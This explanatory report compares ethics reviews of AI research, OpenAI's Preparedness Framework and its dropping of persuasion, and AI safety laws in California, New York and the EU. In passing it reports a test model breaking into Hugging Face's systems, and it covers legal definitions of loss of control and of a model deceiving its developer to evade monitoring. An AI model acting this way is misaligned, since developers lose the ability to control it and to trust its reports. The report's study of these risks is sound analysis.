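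A second team was developing models to analyse satellite-style images for environmental purposes. It argued that the project's marginal risk was small because authoritarian governments already had the resources to build such models for surveillance. The panel objected that this argument relied on an assumption about what those governments would find attractive, but did not require a reply.

The remaining project was a sensor to detect stress at work, which an employer could use to spy on staff. A research board would mostly have asked about the volunteers wearing the sensor, but Stanford's panel made the team think about employees who might have to wear it later. The researchers' first answer was about protecting the data. After more discussion, they promised to explain the privacy features of their design in every paper they published, in the hope that others would copy them.

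### What the evaluation found

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It asked for a further response on all six large-grant proposals and ten of the seed-grant proposals. It eventually supported every project, although at least one panel member had wanted to veto several.

Bernstein and colleagues read the statements and the panel's comments on the 35 seed grants and sorted the issues into 14 themes. On 26 of the projects, the panel raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. These were the main themes:

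| Issue | Projects where the researchers raised it | Projects where the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is represented in the data or among users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for a research board, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Misuse by others | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society, such as job losses | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

Harm to particular groups was the only one of these that the panel added more often than researchers had raised it. This is decent evidence that a second reader with a different background notices things researchers miss, and group harm is what the Common Rule does least to catch. The overlap with research boards was a nuisance, and one researcher complained that it felt like doing the same paperwork again.

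The organisers also surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and received responses from 23 of the 35 projects. Among respondents, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their research. Every respondent was willing to go through it again, although 37% of those the panel had not asked for a further response would do so only if required.

The review's effects looked more modest in interviews, where four of the 16 researchers could name a concrete change to their project. Two of those changes were significant. One engineering team was thinking of reorganising its research on buildings around privacy. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work. Most of the rest saw no effect, and one had already collected the data the panel was asking about.

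The evaluation has no comparison group and no measure of what researchers thought beforehand. A few had applied for the grant because of the ethics review, so they may have been unusually sympathetic. The people who designed the review also wrote the study, though they brought in outside researchers for the interviews. Above all, the study measures opinions and plans, so it cannot show whether anybody outside Stanford was harmed less. Finding that out would take years, and any reduction in harm might be impossible to attribute to the panel.

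Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that the panel might approve a health-care algorithm that later proves to have racial bias, citing Obermeyer's study. The instructions to applicants use such an algorithm as an example and suggest collecting data to check it for bias against under-represented groups. This check would help only if someone chose the right test. The hospital data in Obermeyer's study included Black patients, and a check based on cost would have found little wrong. The algorithm in that study was also a commercial product, so its makers would never have applied to Stanford for a grant.

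Eleven of the researchers interviewed thought the panel should be able to reject an especially bad proposal, but some disliked the idea of a veto. One engineer feared that grants would come to depend on a combined score for science and social good. The organisers reply that academics remain free to find money elsewhere. This is a fair defence of academic freedom, but it also means that a determined researcher can avoid the review.

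### Since the first year

By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, involving over 250 researchers and $67 million in AI research funds, according to Stanford HAI (2024). The panel or the applicants had identified bias as a risk in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60% and privacy in 45%. Job losses are not among the seven most common risks listed, although the inequality category may include some.

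One team planned a tool to diagnose cancer, and the discussion turned to whether insurers might use it to refuse claims. The case resembles the invented dementia test, but here a reviewer was allowed to raise that harm. Another team was building a model to predict which new chemicals are toxic, and realised while writing its statement that someone could use the model to design poisons. The panel wanted stronger safeguards than the team first offered. The researchers consulted federal officials and industry, found the existing guidance inadequate and went back to the panel for help.

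The reviewers did not have an answer either. David Magnus, one of the founders, said that researchers wanted to prevent misuse "but had no idea of what to do", Stanford HAI reports. The group later wrote a framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine. So a wider remit can bring in a harm before anyone has the expertise to deal with it. In this case, having to face the problem led the group to develop that expertise.

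The review of AI grants has been harder to expand. It covered 41 proposals in its first year and roughly 120 over the following years, or about 30 a year. Magnus said early on that reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals would be a very different job from reviewing 40. Waeiss and colleagues still describe scale as the main difficulty and fear that a larger version would become a checklist.

Other institutions review AI research at different stages. For projects with complex ethical issues, the European Research Council can write researchers' promises into the grant contract, which gives those promises more force. Conferences check papers after the research is done. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted several papers in 2021 only on ethical conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds. In 2023, organisers of another conference,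 ICLR, screened 190 papers flagged for ethical concerns. Reviewers can still demand changes to a finished paper, but the researchers chose their data and design long before.

The National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, already requires grant applicants to describe how their work could benefit society. Stanford's reviewers and Stanford HAI have urged it to ask how the work could harm society too. This would remove from grant applications the same imbalance that Schwartz criticised in the Common Rule.

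### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Waeiss and colleagues say that only the United States prohibits research ethics committees from considering downstream consequences. Swiss rules applied to an experiment by University of Zurich researchers that became public in April 2025. The ethics committee in that case was not bound by the American prohibition, but it still had trouble with a harm to a community.

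The experiment took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over about four months, the researchers posted more than 1,700 comments written by AI models, without telling anyone. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers used another model to guess the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, to tailor the argument to that person. A draft of the results reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did.

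The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in 2024. The university told the press that the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging. The committee's advice, which was not legally binding, was to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers went ahead without telling participants and knowingly broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify it.

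The forum's volunteer moderators complained that the researchers had harmed individual users by manipulating them without consent, in some cases on painful subjects. They also wrote that the study harmed the forum as a whole, because people go there to argue with other people, and that publishing it would encourage more researchers to experiment on online communities. They added that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee.

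According to the moderators, the university first responded by issuing a formal warning to the lead researcher. It considered the risks, such as trauma, minimal and the findings important, so it thought suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The university thus answered the complaint about harm to individual users but said little about harm to the forum. After a public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. The university announced a further investigation and said the committee planned a stricter process that would include coordinating with online communities before experiments on them.

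An American board under the Common Rule could also have weighed much of this. The users who received the comments would have been human subjects, because the researchers were communicating with them to study their reactions. The board could have counted their distress and would have needed grounds to waive their consent. Under SACHRP's advice, it could also have considered direct harm to the rest of the forum, but only if that harm exceeded the ordinary risks of daily life, and a board might well decide that encountering deception online is one of those risks.

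The board should not have counted the chance that propagandists would copy the method, although it could have credited the study with warning the public about them. The Swiss committee was free to consider both. Its published advice dealt with how the researchers treated participants and the platform, and it plans to speak to the community first in future. That would probably have stopped this experiment, because the moderators wrote that they would have refused.

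## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: five criteria and the removal of persuasion

Companies review most commercial AI models themselves, largely under their own rules, without a research board or university panel. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the reviewer is an internal committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group. It reads the test results for a new model and recommends whether to release it. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and can do so without the group. A committee of the board of directors oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

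The group's remit comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and the second on 15 April 2025. The second version introduced five criteria that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it, and dropped persuasion from the list of tracked risks.

### The five tests

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a model capability only if it could lead to "severe harm", which the company defines as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The capability must also meet four other criteria.

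| Test | What has to be true | A harm that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm | A danger nobody has thought of yet |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt a test that closely tracks the potential for the harm | A gradual loss of trust between citizens |
| Severe | The path could end in severe harm as OpenAI defines it | One user's death after wrong medical advice |
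| Net new | Nobody could do this at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI | A crime that anyone could already commit with a library book |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it | Job losses over five years, if retraining and benefits can make up for them |

A capability that meets all five criteria becomes a tracked category. The three tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. OpenAI tests for these before each major release and sets two levels of danger. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

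A capability that fails some of the tests but could still contribute to severe harm can become a research category, which OpenAI studies without setting such levels. Other company policies deal with everything else. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many smaller harms, and that it set a high bar here so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size. That is a sensible reason for a short list, since a committee that had to study every possible harm would study few of them well.

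The definition of severe harm does not specify whether the deaths must come from one event. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 3,000 people over ten years, the total would seem to qualify. The harm would probably still not meet the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, because OpenAI could correct the chatbot after the first few deaths.

The definition also leaves out probability. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies. They gave OpenAI some credit for quantifying severe harm, but found it unclear how likely such harm must be before the company would refuse to accept the risk.

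The measurability criterion is unusual because it depends on what reviewers can test for, and a harm can be just as serious when no test for it exists. But without a test, the Safety Advisory Group has little to base a decision on. The 2023 version of the framework had a category for "unknown unknowns". Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, welcomed its removal in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, writing that the category never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. Unknown risks are still a problem, and Stelling's team found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for them.

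A capability that fails any one of the five criteria is not tracked. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to this rule in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Of the eight listed harms, only a novice making a pathogen clearly meets all five criteria. Breaking into one firm's servers does too little damage to count as severe, although OpenAI's cybersecurity tests might well show that a model could do it.

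### Biological weapons, nuclear weapons and persuasion

OpenAI has not published a verdict on each capability for each test, so some of its reasoning has to be inferred.

Help with biological weapons is the harm that most easily meets the five criteria. A model could answer questions for a person with basic technical training, who then makes and releases a known pathogen. OpenAI measures this capability with expert-written questions about five stages of that process, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. An outbreak could kill thousands of people, and nobody can undo the deaths. The harm is net new if the same person could not have caused it with the tools available in 2021.

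The "High" level for biology is still vague. It refers to "meaningful" help for novices, and Stein-Perlman pointed out that this could mean enabling 0.01% of them or all of them. Even so, OpenAI outlined stronger safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached that level, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI moved nuclear weapons from the tracked list to the research list in April 2025, although a nuclear explosion is about as severe and sudden as a harm can be. It explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. The last reason suggests that OpenAI did not consider the risk measurable enough to track. The difficulty of getting materials and equipment may also have made the risk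 seem less plausible, because a chatbot cannot supply enriched uranium. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons, and it plans to consult the US government.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Its only explanation was that the framework covers risks meeting "a specific definition of severe harms" and that persuasion does "not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which criterion persuasion failed to meet.

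Persuasion most likely failed the test of severity. OpenAI mentions the definition of severe harm in the same sentence, and an election won by deceit has no obvious death toll or financial cost. A capability that could contribute to severe harm can also go on the research list even if it fails other tests, as help with nuclear weapons did. OpenAI did not put persuasion on that list, which suggests that it doubted persuasion could cause severe harm at all. This inference is uncertain because the framework says only that OpenAI "may decide" to put a capability on either list.

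The other tests give less clear results. Persuasion is at least partly measurable, since OpenAI had been measuring it. Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) that recent models had already reached "medium" risk. But a model's ability to change someone's opinion in a test may not closely track the chance of a disaster. Propaganda is not new, but tailoring it to millions of people at almost no cost probably is, and the net-new test takes scale and cost into account. Opinions usually change slowly and can change back, but if they decide an election, the result normally stands for years.

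The decision to remove persuasion looks less consistent beside OpenAI's treatment of AI self-improvement, which it tracks because faster AI research could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". Faster research, like mass manipulation, would lead to thousands of deaths only through many steps. OpenAI could answer that it can at least measure the speed of research. Its "Critical" level for self-improvement includes a model that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI could also argue that a loss of human control might be permanent, but it still kept a category whose harm is remote and uncertain.

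### The case for moving persuasion elsewhere

OpenAI said it removed persuasion because many problems of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Its examples were a technical standard for showing where an image or video came from and state laws on the same subject. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) names the company policies that would cover persuasion instead. The Model Spec, a document on how OpenAI's models should behave, rules out manipulating political views. Usage rules restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and investigators look for customers who run influence operations.

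An unnamed AI safety researcher outside OpenAI defended this approach in a *Fortune* report, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical weapon. Persuasion can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. Whether persuasion is harmful depends on who uses it and why, which a company can see more of after release. Stein-Perlman also thought the removal was right. He worried somewhat about models that manipulate or deceive, but less about OpenAI's focus, models that change people's views.

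Other critics thought persuasion belonged in the framework. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several policy institutes, told *Fortune* that persuasion can be extremely dangerous to children and people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. Her objection is really to the severity threshold, which is based on the number of victims rather than their vulnerability. Mowshowitz could accept that society has to deal with much of the problem, but in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* he argued that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". He wanted persuasion kept at least as a research category.

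The timing of the removal gives some reason to suspect a commercial motive. According to Goldman and Kahn, OpenAI had said under the 2023 version that it would not release a model above "medium" risk, and its recent models had already reached that level for persuasion, so a higher rating could have blocked a release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on it. The timing does not prove a commercial motive, however, and OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels for every category at the same time, saying they had played no part in its actual work.

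The new policies cover some of the same harm. They ban customers from using the models for political campaigning, and investigators can close an account once they find it breaking the rule. But the policies don't set a level of persuasive power at which OpenAI would hold a model back, and the rule does little about a manipulator whom the investigators miss. In the Zurich experiment, Reddit's users apparently did not notice the AI comments for months.

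### Compared with 2021, or compared with a rival

The net-new test compares a model with what people could do before frontier AI. OpenAI gives 2021 as an example baseline, and the "High" level for biology uses that year. The company does not explain the choice, but 2021 was the last full year before the release of ChatGPT. For self-improvement, the baseline is 2024.

A fixed baseline prevents a company from excusing its model by pointing out that other models are just as dangerous. If five rival models already help novices make pathogens, a sixth that gives the same help still counts, because the baseline is 2021, when none of the six existed.

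Another part of the framework lets the comparison move. Suppose a rival develops or releases a model at the "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards. The world is then more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, and OpenAI's own safeguards can prevent less of the total harm. Once it has rigorously confirmed that this has happened, the company may adjust the safeguards it requires for that capability, on three conditions:

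- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

This is reasoning about marginal risk, and it can be correct for a single decision. If a terrorist can get the same help elsewhere, a refusal by OpenAI may not save anyone. But this reasoning becomes a problem when several companies use it in turn.

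In an invented example, people in 2021 expect biological attacks to kill an average of 10 people a year. Five companies then each release a model that adds 8 expected deaths a year, and a reviewer counts only increases of at least 10.

| Release | Expected deaths a year | Added since 2021 | Added since the previous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2021) | 10 | 0 | – |
| First | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 26 | 16 | 8 |
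| Third | 34 | 24 | 8 |
| Fourth | 42 | 32 | 8 |
| Fifth | 50 | 40 | 8 |

The second release and every later one count if the baseline stays fixed at 2021, but none of them counts if the baseline moves up after each release, even though together they have added 40 deaths a year.

The result can be worse when the models are substitutes. Suppose an attacker needs only one capable model and two are available. Removing both would prevent the attack, but removing only one would save nobody, so the marginal risk of each is zero. A reviewer who assesses one model at a time will therefore not count the deaths from the attack.

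OpenAI's conditions limit this problem without solving it. The company would presumably judge overall risk against a world that the rival's release had already made more dangerous, so each small reduction in safeguards could pass. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival may be a weak limit. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 50%, OpenAI could drop to 51% and still comply. The requirement to announce the change may be the most useful of the three, because outsiders could then object.

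Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, said of the 2025 update that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone". Goldman and Kahn reported these reactions and OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust" its requirements, but left out the conditions that immediately follow that statement in the announcement. Stein-Perlman read the conditions and liked the clause, although he did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than a rival. He thought a public promise with evidence was better than nothing, and that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit its safeguards were inadequate.

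The Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The three conditions do not apply to this judgment, so a rival's carelessness could influence an ordinary release decision without any announcement.

Other companies make similar comparisons in their frameworks. In the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because the added risk "attributable to us would be small". Meta committed to stop developing a dangerous model if it could not make the model safe enough, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Read literally, that commitment would not apply to either of two models that could each enable the same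 attack. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

### Manipulation returns in a document written for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet new legal duties in California and the European Union. It lists four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy.

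The 2026 document also sets a lower threshold. The risks it covers include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The 2025 framework's threshold is "thousands" of deaths, which means at least 2,000, or about 40 times as many. Both sets of rules apply at once. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, and the new document as applying parts of it to specific regulations.

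Manipulation is therefore in scope again, but OpenAI has committed to very little. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, it estimates how severe and how probable the harm would be, and it describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous models for each. Manipulation has no tiers, and the company says it is in the early stages of developing an approach, which it calls "exploratory". OpenAI could still have written tiers for manipulation, as it did for loss of control, where it also calls most of them exploratory.

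The missing tiers matter because OpenAI reviews them when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Without a tier for manipulation, it is hard to see what test result could block a model's release on that ground. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may be the best way to deal with such risks. Monitoring could work against a campaign that runs for months from a few accounts, but it is less reassuring if a model runs an influence campaign in the weeks before an election, because people may have voted before anyone detects it.

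By contrast, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), added harmful manipulation to the "critical capability levels" in its safety framework in September 2025. These are the points at which it considers a model dangerous enough to need special safeguards. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations, and so cause severe harm. Its addition suggests that a leading company thought it possible to define a dangerous level of manipulation in advance. That weakens the argument that persuasion is too ambiguous for a safety framework, although it does not show that anyone can measure the level well. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so nobody outside the company can say how much manipulation would be enough to reach the level.

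According to Mowshowitz, other companies' frameworks already omitted persuasion when OpenAI removed it. But the version of Meta's framework that Stelling's team assessed did cover one related harm, listing widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams as a catastrophic outcome under cybersecurity. Scammers use persuasion to get money, and their victims' losses can be added up, unlike damage to an election.

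### The promised revision

In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. During a test, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, OpenAI had found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios called the planned revision a rewrite in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI said more cautiously in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it "will evolve" the framework and intended to involve outside organisations.

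The announced changes mostly concern when reviewers assess a system. OpenAI wants safeguards to apply throughout training as well as at release, and it had already extended its monitoring to more of its training and testing. It did not mention the five criteria, the definition of severe harm or persuasion.

In 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level, and linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. No new version appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page, so the five criteria that excluded persuasion appear to be still in force. OpenAI did update the Model Spec, one of the policies that took over persuasion, on 29 October.

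## Legal definitions of a countable harm in California and the European Union

OpenAI wrote its second set of rules because California and the European Union had started to regulate the most capable AI models. Both now legally require companies to assess certain harms, but they define those harms very differently. California's legislature defined them by a number of victims, a sum of money and a short list of things a model might do. European lawmakers named broad interests, such as public health and fundamental rights, and companies have to work out which risks to those interests are serious enough to count. Under both laws, companies review their own models first, and officials mostly check that work.

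### Catastrophic risk in California

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting "Frontier" Model Developers*. The Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those duties do not cover models trained with less computing, however capable they are.

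A large developer must publish a safety framework for "catastrophic risk", follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. The Act does not forbid anyone to release a dangerous model. In the statute's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a risk is catastrophic only if it has all of these features:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
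- It comes from the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
- The model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
- More than 50 people would die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and losses would exceed $1 billion.
- The harm would arise from "a single incident".
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or evades the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

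The statute specifies the size and kind of harm that counts, but it does not define "foreseeable" or "material", so it sets no minimum probability. One company could treat a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fatal outbreak as material while another ignored it. Each large developer also sets its own thresholds for deciding when a model is capable enough to pose such a risk.

The Act counts deaths and serious injuries together, although OpenAI's compliance document mentions only fatalities. Property can be intangible, so the destruction of valuable data probably counts. A fall in share value does not count. If a cyberattack did $200 million of damage and reduced the victim's market value by $5 billion, only the $200 million would count, which is far below the threshold.

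The Act requires a close causal link for some harms but not for others. It includes downstream harm from weapons, where a terrorist must build and release the weapon after the model gives advice. For cyberattacks and other crimes, it includes only what a model does without meaningful human oversight, which is close to direct harm.

The Act also has three exclusions. One lets a developer leave out the risk from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. The other source must be something "other than a foundation model", the Act's term for a general-purpose AI model, so a developer cannot leave out a risk just because a competitor's model provides the same information.

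The second exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. The third covers lawful activity of the federal government. It could exclude a lot of harm, because a lawful military operation can kill more than 50 people.

### The single-incident rule

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have counted some harms that build up over time. In July 2025 the bill covered harm to more than 100 people from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that month. By September the legislature had lowered the threshold to more than 50 people and deleted "scheme, or course of conduct".

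The lower threshold adds incidents that hurt between 51 and 100 people. The deletion excludes harm that accumulates over many separate events, whatever the total. A model that seriously injures one person a week for ten years, about 520 people in all, therefore cannot be in scope, although one that seriously injures 51 people in a single attack can be.

In the statute, "arising from a single incident" probably applies to deaths as well as property damage, although the sentence is long enough that the phrase could be read as applying only to property damage. The list of things the model must do depends on the same phrase, so under that narrower reading deaths would count whatever the model had done. The law firm Goodwin applies the phrase to both in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

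Four invented cases show how much depends on each part of the definition.

| What a developer foresees | In scope? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| A novice follows a model's expert-level instructions, makes a chemical weapon and seriously injures 60 people at a concert | Yes | All the features are present |
| A criminal directs a model, step by step, through a cyberattack that destroys $1.2 billion of data | Probably not | A human oversees the model |
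| An unsupervised model swindles 3 million people out of $500 each over a year | Probably not | The total is $1.5 billion, but from 3 million separate frauds |
| A faulty update leads a hospital chatbot to recommend a lethal dose to 60 patients in one night | Probably not | The model does nothing on the list |

The concert attack would fall outside if it injured exactly 50 people, or if a textbook already contained much the same instructions.

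The cyberattack would be in scope if the criminal gave the model a single order and then left it unsupervised. This is an odd result, since the victim loses the same data whether or not the criminal supervises the model. The statute does not specify whose oversight counts, and a lawyer could argue that a criminal's supervision is not the "meaningful" kind legislators had in mind. The July draft avoided the problem by including a model's capacity to "assist in" a cyberattack.

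In the swindle, the model commits theft by false pretences, which is on the list. The state could argue that a whole campaign counts as one incident. But the legislature removed wording from the bill that would have covered a campaign, and a court might well treat the removal as deliberate.

An ordinary malfunction can kill 60 people in a night without being a catastrophic risk under the Act. The hospital case has enough victims, and a court could plausibly call it one incident, but it does not qualify because murder and assault generally require some kind of intent. A nurse who made the same mistake might be guilty of manslaughter, which the Act does not mention.

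### Incidents that developers must report

The Act has a separate definition for events that have already happened. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds:

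- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not apply to a test designed to provoke such deception.

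The severity threshold for reporting is much lower than the one for catastrophic risk. One injured person is enough if the developer has lost control of the model, and a model's deception can be reportable even when nobody has been hurt. But a developer need not report the theft of a model's weights if no injury has followed, even though the thief could use the model to hurt people later. The July draft required developers to report any theft of weights.

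A developer would not have to report most of the eight harms used to test a remit. A user's death after wrong medical advice would be reportable only if the developer had lost control of the model. If a model broke into an unrelated firm's servers during a test, the developer would probably not have to report it unless the break-in injured someone or the model had also deceived the developer.

The definition of catastrophic risk also affects what employees can safely disclose. The Act protects staff who work on critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public "resulting from a catastrophic risk". An employee who warned the attorney general that users were becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot would not have this protection unless the company had also broken the Act, though other California laws might still protect them.

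According to the committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the legislature adopted several of these limits to address opponents' concerns. It dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of reportable incident to incidents that actually cause harm.

### New York adopts the same definition

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. That version used the term "critical harm" and a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The legislature then replaced it with the final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which has the same definitions of catastrophic risk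 and critical safety incident as California's main provisions, including the single-incident rule.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Companies will have to report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that it occurred. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation.

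From 2028, a new office in New York's financial regulator will publish an annual report in which it can recommend changes to any part of the Act, including which harms count. California's technology department must also review definitions every year, but only those of the models and companies the law covers, not the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Emergo by UL, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, quotes the definition in Article 3(65), which has three main elements:

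- The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, for example through companies that build products on a model.

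The EU definition sets no minimum number of victims and doesn't require a single event. Diffuse harm can clearly qualify, even if it is slight for each person, as long as it reaches enough people. "Significant" is as vague as California's "material", but it applies to the harm's severity as well as its likelihood.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, turns this definition into a procedure. The Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that every signatory must assess:

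- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

For each of these, a signatory must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It can go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The Code is stricter here than the California Act, which requires a company to follow its own framework but does not require the framework to contain a rule for stopping.

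### How a company identifies further risks

A signatory must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. It first lists risks that might be systemic, drawing on examples in the Code's appendix. These examples are much broader than anything in the California Act. They include risks to public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, the welfare of animals and other non-humans, economic security and democratic processes, as well as concentration of power and fake or stolen intimate images. The signatory then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic.

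Emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, belongs on the first list because it concerns public mental health. The company then considers some characteristics that make a risk more likely to be systemic. Dependence increases with the number of users and may be hard to reverse, both of which count towards including it. It lacks another of the characteristics, speed, because it develops slowly.

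The appendix also names three "essential" characteristics, which repeat the Act's definition. One is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Companies could disagree, without obvious bad faith, about whether attachment to chatbots meets this requirement. One could argue that the most advanced models are not the source of the problem because people became attached to much simpler chatbots. Another could include the risk because a more capable model is a more convincing companion.

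Fake intimate images raise the same difficulty. The appendix names them as an example, but far less capable image generators can produce them. A signatory could put them on its first list, as the Code requires, and then remove them because the risk isn't specific to advanced models.

The company makes this decision. It has to consider incidents, near misses, evidence about similar models and relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If in doubt, it must interpret the appendix in good faith, considering how likely and severe the harm is. It also has to send the AI Office a report before it puts a model on the market, and BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that this report covers how the company identified its risks. The Office can therefore question an omission, but the procedure does not require the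 Office to approve the list.

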